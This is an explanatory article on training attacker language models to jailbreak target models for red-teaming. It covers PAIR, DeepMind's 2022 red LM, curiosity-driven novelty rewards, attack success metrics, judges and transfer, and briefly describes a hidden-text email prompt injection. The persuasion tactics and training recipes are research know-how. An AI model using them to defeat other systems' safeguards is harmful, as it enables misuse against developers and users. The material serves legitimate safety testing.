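# Training a language model to write jailbreaks for testing other models

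## What it means to train one language model to attack another

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each next token is. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to decline requests for harmful help. One way to test how well that training holds is to train a second language model, the attacker, to write messages that get the first model, the target, to comply. This work goes back to an attacker DeepMind trained in 2022, and researchers added rewards for novelty in 2024. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting results from a trained attacker in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document it publishes alongside a model.

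Models learn to decline harmful requests through refusal training. In the simplest version, developers add some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

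Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests by their apparent intent, which people can hide, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The team, at OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two versions of a technical question that asked for the same information. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious. A jailbreak deliberately exploits this sensitivity to wording by rephrasing a request the model should refuse so that the model complies.

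For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to multiply a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however the user phrased the question. Yuan and colleagues report better safety on ambiguous requests. Still, nobody has a method that makes testing unnecessary. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. No single method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour correctable through small edits.

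Red teaming is the usual name for such testing. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes it as a controlled exercise, typically run by the developer, that simulates malicious use to find and fix weaknesses. Human red teamers are slow and expensive, so there is interest in automating their work.

Red teamers also test for prompt injection, which is easily confused with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the model should withhold, whereas in a prompt injection someone else attacks the user by planting an instruction in material the model reads while working. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the reader's AI assistant to forward a month of private messages. The difference affects training because a program can often check whether the messages were sent, but a person or a model has to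 read a jailbroken reply and judge how bad it is.

### One request through the loop

That reader is the judge, the third part of the system after the attacker and the target. It may be a person, but in training it is nearly always a classifier or another language model. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a simple loop. The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. The target is Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the judge is a classifier built for the HarmBench safety benchmark.

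In each round of training, the attacker receives 96 harmful requests and writes 16 rewordings of each, which makes 1,536 attacks. The rewordings differ because the program samples each token at random from the attacker's probabilities. The target answers each rewording, and the judge marks the answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training program then changes the attacker's weights slightly, so that wordings like the successful ones become more probable and wordings like the failures become less probable. The updated attacker starts the next round.

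The judge has to score the answer against REQUEST, not against the rewording. Otherwise the attacker could earn its reward by turning REQUEST into a milder question that the target model readily answers. The rewording must still ask for what the original asked for, a property researchers call intent preservation. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) protect it by separately scoring the attacker's text for faithfulness to the request, coherence and adherence to the assigned strategy. They also let the exchange run for up to five turns, with the attacker reading each reply before it writes again.

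### Paying for the search once

Lin and colleagues treat every automated attack as a search through possible wordings for the few that work. Many methods start that search over for each request, including PAIR, which prompts an attacker model without training it. Training an attacker does the searching in advance. Tava's attacker writes 36,864 attacks over 24 rounds of training, and the target has to answer practically all of them. After that, each new attack requires generating only one short piece of text. A search that used 500 queries per request would pass 36,864 queries on its 74th request, though this comparison ignores the compute needed to update the attacker's weights.

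Quick attacks from a trained model can also be strong. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a trained attacker wrote ten prompts per request with no iterative search and did about as well as strong methods that adapt as they go. Its success rate against the open model Qwen2.5-7B was nearly 56%. The drawback of training is that the attacker carries over tactics that worked on its training target, and these may not suit the next one.

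There are two main ways to update the attacker's weights using the results of a search. Supervised fine-tuning collects attacks that have already worked and trains the attacker to imitate them, by raising the probability of each token given the request and the tokens before it. Basic refusal training uses the same procedure with different examples. Fine-tuning is limited because the attacker learns to write more attacks like those already found and learns nothing from failures. Reinforcement learning has the attacker write its own attempts and uses the judge's verdicts, good and bad, to adjust it. The two methods combine well because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to start improving the attacker, and imitation can supply them.

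One might suspect that the training only removes the attacker's reluctance, since most attackers start out as safety-trained models themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues have figures that speak against this. They used Qwen2.5-14B to write single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 for the HarmBench requests. With instructions alone it succeeded on 33% of them. A version with its refusals trained away managed 25.5%, no better than the original, while the version trained as an attacker reached 79.5%. A model needs to be willing in order to attack, but willingness doesn't teach it what works. (These are small models, and the team limits its conclusion to that range.)

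### The objective, and what β does

Most trained attackers maximise some version of one quantity, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ. It is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the attacks x that π writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π comes to favour texts that π₀ would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

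The effect of β is easiest to see in the exact solution. The attacker that maximises this quantity gives each attack a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where R(x) is the attack's average reward. Suppose one attack always succeeds, with reward 1, and another always fails, with reward 0. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 2.7, which hardly changes the model. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. So a large β leaves the attacker close to where it began, and if the starting model was a poor attacker it stays one. With a very small β, the attacker is free to drift into gibberish that happens to fool the judge, or to settle on one trick. At β = 0 the objective can't even tell the difference between an attacker with a thousand winning attacks and one that repeats a single winner forever. Both score the maximum.

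In theory, any β above zero should preserve variety, because at the optimum two equally successful attacks keep the relative probabilities they had before training. Real training doesn't reach that optimum because it can only reinforce the attacks it happens to sample. The first few that succeed become more likely, so they are sampled and reinforced again. Hong and colleagues tried a range of values for β and found that raising it made attacks more varied but less effective, and that no value gave both variety and effectiveness.

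The reward still has to become a change in the weights, and many of the recent attackers use GRPO, group-relative policy optimization, for this. It compares each attack with the others written for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87. A lone success on a hard request therefore has more than twice as much influence on the weight update as each success on an easier one. When all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the rewards are equal and the group contributes no reward signal.

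The update multiplies the advantage by the change in each token's probability, within limits. In Tava's version, once a token in a successful attack has become 20% more probable than it was at the start of the update, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 discourages the attacker from moving away from the starting model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used 0.001. Both penalties are weak, and the GRPO formula does not reward an attack for differing from the others. As one would expect, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker came to use only a narrow set of framings as training went on.

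### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) often means the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds, rather than the share of all attacks that succeed. ASR@k is the rate when the attacker gets k tries per request. Before any training, Tava's attacker succeeded on its first try for 1 of 26 test requests, an ASR@1 of 3.8%. With eight tries per request, it succeeded on 6 of the 26, an ASR@8 of 23.1%.

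If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, ten tries give 9.6% and 392 tries give 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival called GCG. The 89% came from sampling 392 replies per request and keeping the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply per request. The gap may reflect a difference between the methods, but nobody can tell from those two numbers.

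There is also no general way to convert one rate into the other, because the average doesn't show how success is spread over requests. A target that always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest has an ASR of 10% whether the attacker gets one try or a thousand. If a target instead has an independent 10% chance of complying on each try at any request, its ASR@1 is also 10%, but its ASR@10 is 65%. Real systems fall in between. In Anthropic's tests of planted instructions in coding tasks, an attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 5, with an older model answering whatever a safety classifier diverted, followed the instruction in 2.68% of attempts, but at least one attempt worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent 2.68% chance of working, at least one would have worked in practically all 40, so some scenarios must have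 been much harder than others.

The judge brings in errors of its own. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two target models that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of replies from each. The judge reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. Such mistakes also distort the training of an attacker, because the judge's verdict is the reward. When the judge wrongly counts replies as harmful, the attacker learns to seek more of them.

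### Measuring how much attacks differ

A high ASR can come from small variations on one attack, so researchers also report diversity. Self-BLEU, one of three common measures of diversity, compares wording. It checks how many of each attack's short word sequences also occur in the other attacks in the set, then averages the results. Hong and colleagues use sequences of two to five words. A lower score is better because it means less repetition.

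Embedding distance is meant to measure how much attacks differ in meaning. A separate model turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the usual summary is the average distance over all pairs. Tactic counts are a coarser measure. A person or a model sorts the attacks into families, such as role-play or hypothetical framing, and reports the number of families and each family's share of the attacks.

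These measures can give different results. An attacker that rewords the same trick every time will look diverse by Self-BLEU but not by tactic. An attacker that writes random text will score well on any of the three measures even though its attacks fail, so Hong and colleagues measure diversity only among attacks that elicit replies above a given toxicity threshold.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means success outside the conditions of training, and papers use the word for at least four different tests.

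The easiest test to run is to send existing attacks to a new target model. Anthropic did this for AI agents that use a web browser, with attacks that professional red teamers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. With no safeguards in place, the attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 6.04% against the earlier Fable 5. This kind of test shows whether old weaknesses persist, but not what an attacker would find by writing new attacks for the new model.

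Researchers can run a trained attacker on a new target without changing the attacker's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a multi-turn attacker against GPT-4.1, then ran it on three smaller open models it hadn't been trained against, where it succeeded on between 82% and 93% of requests. These models are weaker than GPT-4.1, so moving from a weaker target to a stronger one would be a harder test.

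An attacker may also learn tricks that work only for the requests it trained on. The same attacker was trained on requests from a list called AdvBench. Against GPT-4.1, it scored 90% on AdvBench requests held back from training and 91% on requests from another list, HarmBench. The score of SEMA, a rival attacker built from the same starting model and also trained on AdvBench, fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as a sign that their method generalises better. But both lists consist of openly harmful requests, so the HarmBench requests are similar to those used in training.

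The last kind of success is against a target that the developer has patched, usually by training it on the attacks found so far. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that a target trained alongside its attacker resists that attacker relatively well. It is less clear that such a target resists other attackers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target against one of their own attackers, its failure rate on HarmBench dropped from 18.8% to 4.7%, but on DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect that the attacker's repertoire was too narrow, and that the target had learned to refuse the few framings it kept seeing.

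## PAIR, an attacker that is prompted and not trained

An attacker can rely on a few tactics even without training. An early example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to find readable jailbreaks using only ordinary access to the target. Papers on trained attackers still use it as a baseline.

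PAIR's attacker is an off-the-shelf chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in most of the experiments. It writes an attack, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker uses the result to write another attack. This loop resembles reinforcement learning, but it never changes the attacker's weights. The attacker improves only because the text it reads before each new attempt includes its earlier ones, which is called in-context learning. The improvement lasts only as long as the conversation, so the attacker starts the next request with the same instructions and weights.

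Chao and colleagues leave training to future work, suggesting at the end of their paper that a dataset of jailbreaks could be used to fine-tune "a red teaming LLM". Such a model would be closer to R2J, Jailbreak-R1 and Auto-RT, which learn to rewrite a given request.

### Four steps and thirty streams

The attacker begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model reads before a conversation. It contains REQUEST, a style of persuasion and a few examples. PAIR then repeats four steps:

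1. The attacker writes a candidate attack, along with a short note on how to improve on the previous one.
2. The target answers the candidate.
3. The judge reads the candidate and the answer, and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1, the program stops and keeps the attack. After a 0, it adds the candidate, the answer and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

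The attacker receives this whole history, but the target receives only the latest message. Every successful attack is therefore a single message that testers can store and send to other models.

Chao and colleagues call each of these conversations a stream. They run 30 streams per request, each with at most 3 rounds, so the target answers no more than 90 messages. The streams use different styles of persuasion: role-play, logical appeals and appeals to authority.

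PAIR uses many short streams because extra rounds added little. When streams could run for up to 12 rounds, the attacker was most likely to succeed in the first or second. Although PAIR is named for refinement, much of its success seems to come from fresh starts. Similarly, in *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to US crimes, an attack that used five persuasion techniques with no refinement did nearly as well as PAIR on Gemini models.

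Even a weak attacker benefits from ninety tries. However, Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero. Repeating a message would then get practically the same reply, so PAIR's gains from more tries have to come from new wordings.

### Results on the models of the time

The main test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, ten in each of ten categories of harm. The target models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

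| Target | PAIR's ASR | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded |

Chao and colleagues credit the low rates on Llama-2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training.

The figures for queries per success exclude the requests on which PAIR failed. If each failure used all 90 queries, the 100 requests to GPT-4 took about 5,800 queries, or 121 per success. The same calculation gives 22 per success for Vicuna and about 2,200 for Llama-2. PAIR still takes few queries for a small job. At the GPT-4 rate, PAIR could attempt about 630 requests before it used as many queries as Tava's attacker used in training.

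The paper compares PAIR with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. GCG needs the target's weights because it uses gradients to calculate how changing each token would affect the target's reply. The strings it finds usually look like gibberish. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 queries per request. It succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2.

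PAIR looks about 25,000 times more efficient than GCG when measured by queries per success on Vicuna, but the difference in running time is only a factor of about 190 (34 seconds against 1.8 hours). GCG also needed 72 GB of graphics memory, while PAIR ran through public interfaces for about three cents per request.

It is less clear which method is stronger. In an appendix test on 50 AdvBench requests, GCG scored 98% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama-2, while PAIR scored 100% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama-2. GCG was therefore far ahead on Llama-2 in this test, but both methods nearly always failed on that model in the other test. Anyone who cites a GCG or PAIR score as a baseline has to say which set-up it comes from.

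### Sending the same attacks to other models

Chao and colleagues tested transfer by sending the attacks that worked on one target, unchanged, to the others. The attacks that worked on GPT-4 succeeded 71% of the time on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini. They succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2 and Claude Instant, and never on Claude 2.1.

These percentages cover only the requests on which PAIR had already succeeded. It had 48 successes on GPT-4, so 71% means about 34 of those attacks also worked on Vicuna. Attacking Vicuna directly produced 88 successes. Reusing old attacks therefore produced well under half as many successes as a new search, though it needed only one message per request.

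PAIR's attacks that had worked on Vicuna did less well on GPT-4, with a 27% success rate, which fits the idea that transferring attacks to a more resistant target is harder. Their success rate on Gemini was 25%. GCG's attacks on Vicuna had a success rate of only 4% on both GPT-4 and Gemini.

Readable attacks may carry over better to other models because they depend on their meaning, while GCG fits its string to the gradients of one model. Chao and colleagues believe that readable attacks exploit weaknesses that many models share because they learned from similar data. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. In one exception, GCG's attacks from Vicuna did slightly better than PAIR's on GPT-3.5, with 57% against 52%.

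Readable attacks are also harder to filter out. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

### Choosing the judge

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 100 attacks with the target's replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. Three experts labelled every pair, with 95% agreement. The team then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. In the table, a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

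| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| GCG's keyword rules | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the team chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier with public weights. They preferred to miss some jailbreaks rather than count harmless replies as successes, and an open judge lets other researchers repeat the experiment. They write that Llama Guard had the lowest false positive rate, but in their results BERT's was lower, at 4% compared with 7%, although BERT missed about three quarters of the jailbreaks. The sample had about fifty harmless replies, so the gap between the two rates amounts to one or two replies.

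Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks in this sample, so PAIR probably found some successes that the judge did not count. The judge can also count false successes, and a longer search makes this more likely. If Llama Guard had an independent 7% chance of wrongly marking each harmless reply as a jailbreak, 90 such replies would produce at least one false success 99.9% of the time. Yet PAIR scored 0% against Claude 2.1 over as many as 9,000 replies. Llama Guard evidently recognises plain refusals almost perfectly, so its false positives must come mainly from replies that look more like compliance.

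### Narrowness without training

Chao and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. Replacing Mixtral with Vicuna as the attacker lowered the success rate against the Vicuna target from 88% to 78%, and replacing it with GPT-3.5 lowered the rate to 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that the model was harder to keep to the required output format.

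The instructions mattered too. The success rate fell from 93% to 76% without the examples in the system prompt, and to 87% without the note on how to improve. The second drop, of six points, could be mostly chance, because the same pair of models with the full instructions scored 93% in this experiment and 88% in the main one.

When the team tested the three persuasion styles separately on Vicuna, role-play worked on 82 of the 88 requests where any style succeeded. The other styles may have worked on many of the same requests, but they added only six. Mixtral had not been rewarded for using role-play, so either it already wrote good role-play attacks or Vicuna was already weak against them.

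PAIR's success rate fell when streams ran past 50 rounds, because the attacker got stuck in a loop. By then its context was mostly its own earlier attempts and the replies to them, which may have encouraged it to repeat itself.

Role-play is not always the most effective style, and which one works best seems to depend on the attacker, the target and the requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, retested the three styles with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, using 100 HarmBench requests and one stream of three rounds per style. The appeal to authority, usually the weakest style in the original experiments, was the strongest in theirs. It scored 69% against Mistral-7B and 75% against the very small Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 53% and 61% for role-play.

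At least one of the three styles worked on 88% of requests against Mistral-7B and 93% against Qwen3-0.6B. Maple and colleagues conclude that the styles complement one another. However, using all three also triples the number of tries, and the experiment doesn't test the best style alone with three streams. If the styles had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 93% of requests against Mistral-7B. The actual rate of 88% suggests that they tended to succeed on the same easy requests.

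*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "strategy collapse" for automated attackers' tendency to converge on a few familiar patterns, and counts PAIR among the methods affected. It attributes the collapse to the tension between exploring new strategies and reusing ones that already work. But its measurements also show that a model's strategies can lack variety even before it gets any feedback. When Qwen3-4B was only prompted for attack strategies, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.16, compared with 0.50 under the paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations to produce new combinations.

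### PAIR as a baseline on newer targets

The targets in the original attack papers may have been easier to attack than newer models, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also cautions. PAIR still works as described on its old targets. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn published attacks into runnable code, and their version of PAIR scored 64% on GPT-4, close to the 62% in the original appendix.

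Fang and colleagues also grouped 30 attacks by how they search. Attacks that use the target's replies to improve, including PAIR, had an average success rate of 71.5% on GPT-4 but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that write many candidates and keep the best averaged 50.9% on GPT-5.1. Uninformative refusals may explain part of this gap, since a refining attacker can learn little from them, but the groups also contain different attacks, which may differ in other ways.

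Results for PAIR alone vary widely between recent models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of attacks that each model resisted, which corresponds to a success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, 80% on Gemini 3 Flash, 25% on GPT-5 mini, 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1% on Qwen3.5-27B. Newer models are therefore not always resistant. Resistance can also make a model less helpful. Qwen3.5-27B handled only 43% of prompts correctly on a test of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects.

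The choice of judge can change the result just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of PAIR, with three streams of three rounds, on 50 AdvBench requests. Its success rate against Qwen3-8B was 90% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 34% when a trained classifier judged the replies, and 20% when a language model judged how specific and convincing they were. Even 20% may be too high, because the same language model had also guided the attacks.

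In the same study, the team ran a control that most comparisons lack, sending Llama-2-7B each request 100 times without rewording it, at a temperature of 0.8. The language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of requests, compared with 8% for the small PAIR run, which got at most nine replies per request. So an attacker's ASR means little without the ASR of plain repetition over the same number of tries.

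Liu and colleagues compare PAIR with their own attacker, which they trained with GRPO. PAIR scored 42% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% on GPT-4 Turbo, while the trained attacker scored 89% and 83%. But they appear to have developed the attacks against Llama-2-7B and then sent the text to the other models. If so, PAIR could not refine its attacks against the models that produced these scores.

Another of their experiments measures the effect of training more cleanly. They gave Qwen3-4B a strategy and a request, and had it write the attack. Against Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B succeeded 30% of the time with instructions alone, 41% with examples of successful attacks in its prompt, and 77% after training. The trained version also did best against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in its training, succeeding 89% of the time compared with 60% for instructions alone.

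## DeepMind's 2022 attacker and the novelty rewards added in 2024

Trained attackers predate PAIR. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a "red LM" (red-team language model) at DeepMind to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Unlike most later attackers, it writes its questions from scratch instead of rewriting a harmful request, so there is no original intent to preserve. Any offensive reply counts as a success. Because the attacker chooses its subject as well as its wording, training can reduce the variety of both.

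The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot with 280 billion weights and no refusal training. It was the text-prediction model Gopher with a hand-written introduction placed before each conversation to make it behave like an assistant. The attacker was also Gopher. For the judge, the team fine-tuned a smaller Gopher, with 1.4 billion weights, on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. The judge estimates the probability that a reply is offensive, and it was 84.5% accurate on data of that kind.

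### Four ways to write the questions

Perez and colleagues compared four methods, each of which builds on the questions from the simplest one.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker only continues the opening of a numbered list of questions. The team collected 500,000 different questions this way, without training the attacker. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

Few-shot generation puts five of those questions into the list before the attacker continues it. A program picks them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0. The attacker's weights stay the same, as they do in PAIR.

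Supervised learning trains the attacker to imitate the successful questions. The team trained on 90% of them and used the rest to check progress. They went through the data only once so that the attacker's questions would keep some of their variety.

Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model and lets it write new questions. The reward for a question is

−log(1 − r)

which is 0.7 when the judge is undecided (r = 0.5), 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 4.6 at r = 0.99. The attacker therefore keeps gaining from making the judge more certain, long after the reply counts as offensive. Text without a question mark gets −3, which is worse than any question can score.

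The team used advantage actor-critic to turn the reward into weight updates. The actor is the attacker, and the critic is a small extra network that uses the attacker's internal state at each token to predict the reward the finished question will get. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, training makes the tokens that followed more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of this prediction. Training the 280-billion-weight attacker took a lot of computation, so the team froze 64 of the attacker's 80 layers and spread the work over 128 of Google's TPU machines.

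### What the KL weight does to the questions

Perez and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to collapse onto a single high-reward question, so they added a KL penalty that holds the attacker near the supervised model. Training minimises

α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (actor-critic loss)

and they tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The table compares the results with those of the other methods and with questions that people wrote for the provocation dataset. Its last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher number means more variety.

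| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
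| Human writers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate and cut the share of distinct sequences by more than half. That seems a lot for such a small change, but the penalty acts through an exponential. What matters is its weight relative to the reward, α/(1 − α), which plays the part of β and falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Take one question with r = 0.9 and another with r = 0.1, so that their rewards differ by 2.2. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the better question by exp(2.2/0.67), or about 27, when α is 0.4. When α is 0.3 the factor is about 170. (This is only a rough guide, since the two losses are not on exactly the same scale.)

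At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". They typically asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot often answered with something creepy. Even if all of the other 22% had succeeded, the "invisible" questions would still account for at least 20 of the 42.3 percentage points.

The zero-shot questions had already exposed this weakness. When the team sorted the successful ones into 100 clusters, one cluster held questions about invisibility and about acting without consequences. Because such questions worked so reliably, reinforcement learning trained the attacker to ask about little else. After the first few questions about invisibility, a developer learns almost nothing from more of them.

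With the stronger penalty, α = 0.4, the attacker roughly matched the human writers on both success and variety, but prompting could do about as well. In an appendix, the team used a 7-billion-weight Gopher for few-shot generation, strongly favouring examples that had worked. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. But 36% of its questions were offensive themselves, compared with 13.5% for the trained attacker, and offensive questions are a less interesting test. Still, reinforcement learning clearly beat prompting on success only at the settings where it lost most of its variety.

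The untrained attacker's questions were varied enough to be checked for new kinds of harm. The team searched the replies to all 500,000 for passages of 13 or more consecutive words copied from Gopher's training data, and found 1,709, even though the questions weren't written to elicit copying. The narrower questions about invisibility would have worked poorly for this search because they were tailored to the judge that rewarded them.

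Perez and colleagues recommend using several methods together, some for coverage and others to imitate a determined adversary. Their recommendation doesn't settle whether one attacker could do both.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

Hong and colleagues, at MIT, tried to build such an attacker in 2024. They saw two faults in the earlier objective. It pays in full for a success that the attacker has already had many times, and nothing in it directs the attacker towards questions it hasn't tried. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, borrows from work on robots and video games, where researchers reward a learning program for reaching unfamiliar situations. The attacker maximises the average of

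R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ_E × log π(x) + λ_W × W(x) + λ_M × M(x)

where x is the attack, y is the target's reply and R(y) is the judge's toxicity score, between 0 and 1. The first two terms are the usual objective.

The third term, the entropy bonus, rewards the attacker for writing texts to which it assigns low probability, because −log π(x) is larger for less probable texts. The average of −log π(x) over the attacker's outputs is their entropy, a standard measure of randomness.

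W rewards novel wording, and M rewards novel meaning. W is the negative of the new attack's Self-BLEU score, and M is the negative of the average cosine similarity between its embedding and those of earlier attacks. Both compare the attack with everything the attacker has written since training began, so an attack that scored well early on should score lower if the attacker repeats it. The team set λ_W and λ_M to 1, λ_E to 0.01 and β to 0.001.

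### Why randomness alone does not widen coverage

The entropy bonus looks as if it might be enough. Leaving out the novelty rewards, the attacker that maximises the objective gives each attack a probability proportional to

π₀(x)^(β/(β + λ_E)) × exp(R(x)/(β + λ_E))

With the team's settings, the exponent on π₀ is 1/11. Suppose two attacks succeed equally often, but the starting model was a thousand times more likely to write one than the other. The optimal attacker would keep that ratio with a KL penalty alone, but adding the entropy bonus reduces it to about 1.9 (1000^(1/11)). In theory, the bonus spreads the attacker's output almost evenly over all the attacks that work. That includes gibberish if it works, and in the chat experiments the team added a penalty for text that a separate classifier labeled meaningless.

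However, entropy measures only how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over texts, not how much the texts differ. An attacker that chooses evenly among 1,000 rewordings of one question has the same entropy as one that chooses evenly among 1,000 unrelated questions. Repeating a text also doesn't change its bonus, as long as the attacker's probabilities stay the same. So a more random attacker may keep sampling near the attacks it has already found.

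Hong and colleagues tested this by adding the terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and embedding diversity but did not improve diversity of wording. Adding the Self-BLEU reward increased both kinds of diversity, which were highest with all three terms. Sampling at a higher temperature also helped, but plain reinforcement learning at a temperature of 2.0 was still far behind the curious attacker at 0.7. Too much randomness was harmful, and the success rate dropped considerably when the team raised λ_E to 1.

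A comparison with a rival method supports the point about memory. Casper and colleagues had proposed rewarding variety in the target's replies instead of in the attacks. Hong and colleagues found that their own attacker drew more varied replies than the rival method did, although they never rewarded it for that. They suspect this is because the rival method compares replies only within the current batch, so its attacker can return to replies from earlier batches without losing reward.

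### Results on targets with little safety training

The attacker in all these experiments was the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million weights, about 1/2,000 the size of DeepMind's attacker. Like DeepMind's, it received no harmful requests. In the simplest test, it received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target, another GPT-2, then continued the text. In the chat tests, the attacker received three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth instruction of at most 20 tokens. The baselines were zero-shot and few-shot prompting, reinforcement learning with only a KL penalty, and the method of Casper and colleagues.

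On the film reviews, the curious attacker was about as successful as the other trained attackers, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, a version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, it was more successful and its prompts were more varied. Hong and colleagues think successes are harder to find against these models, so an attacker that keeps exploring finds more of them.

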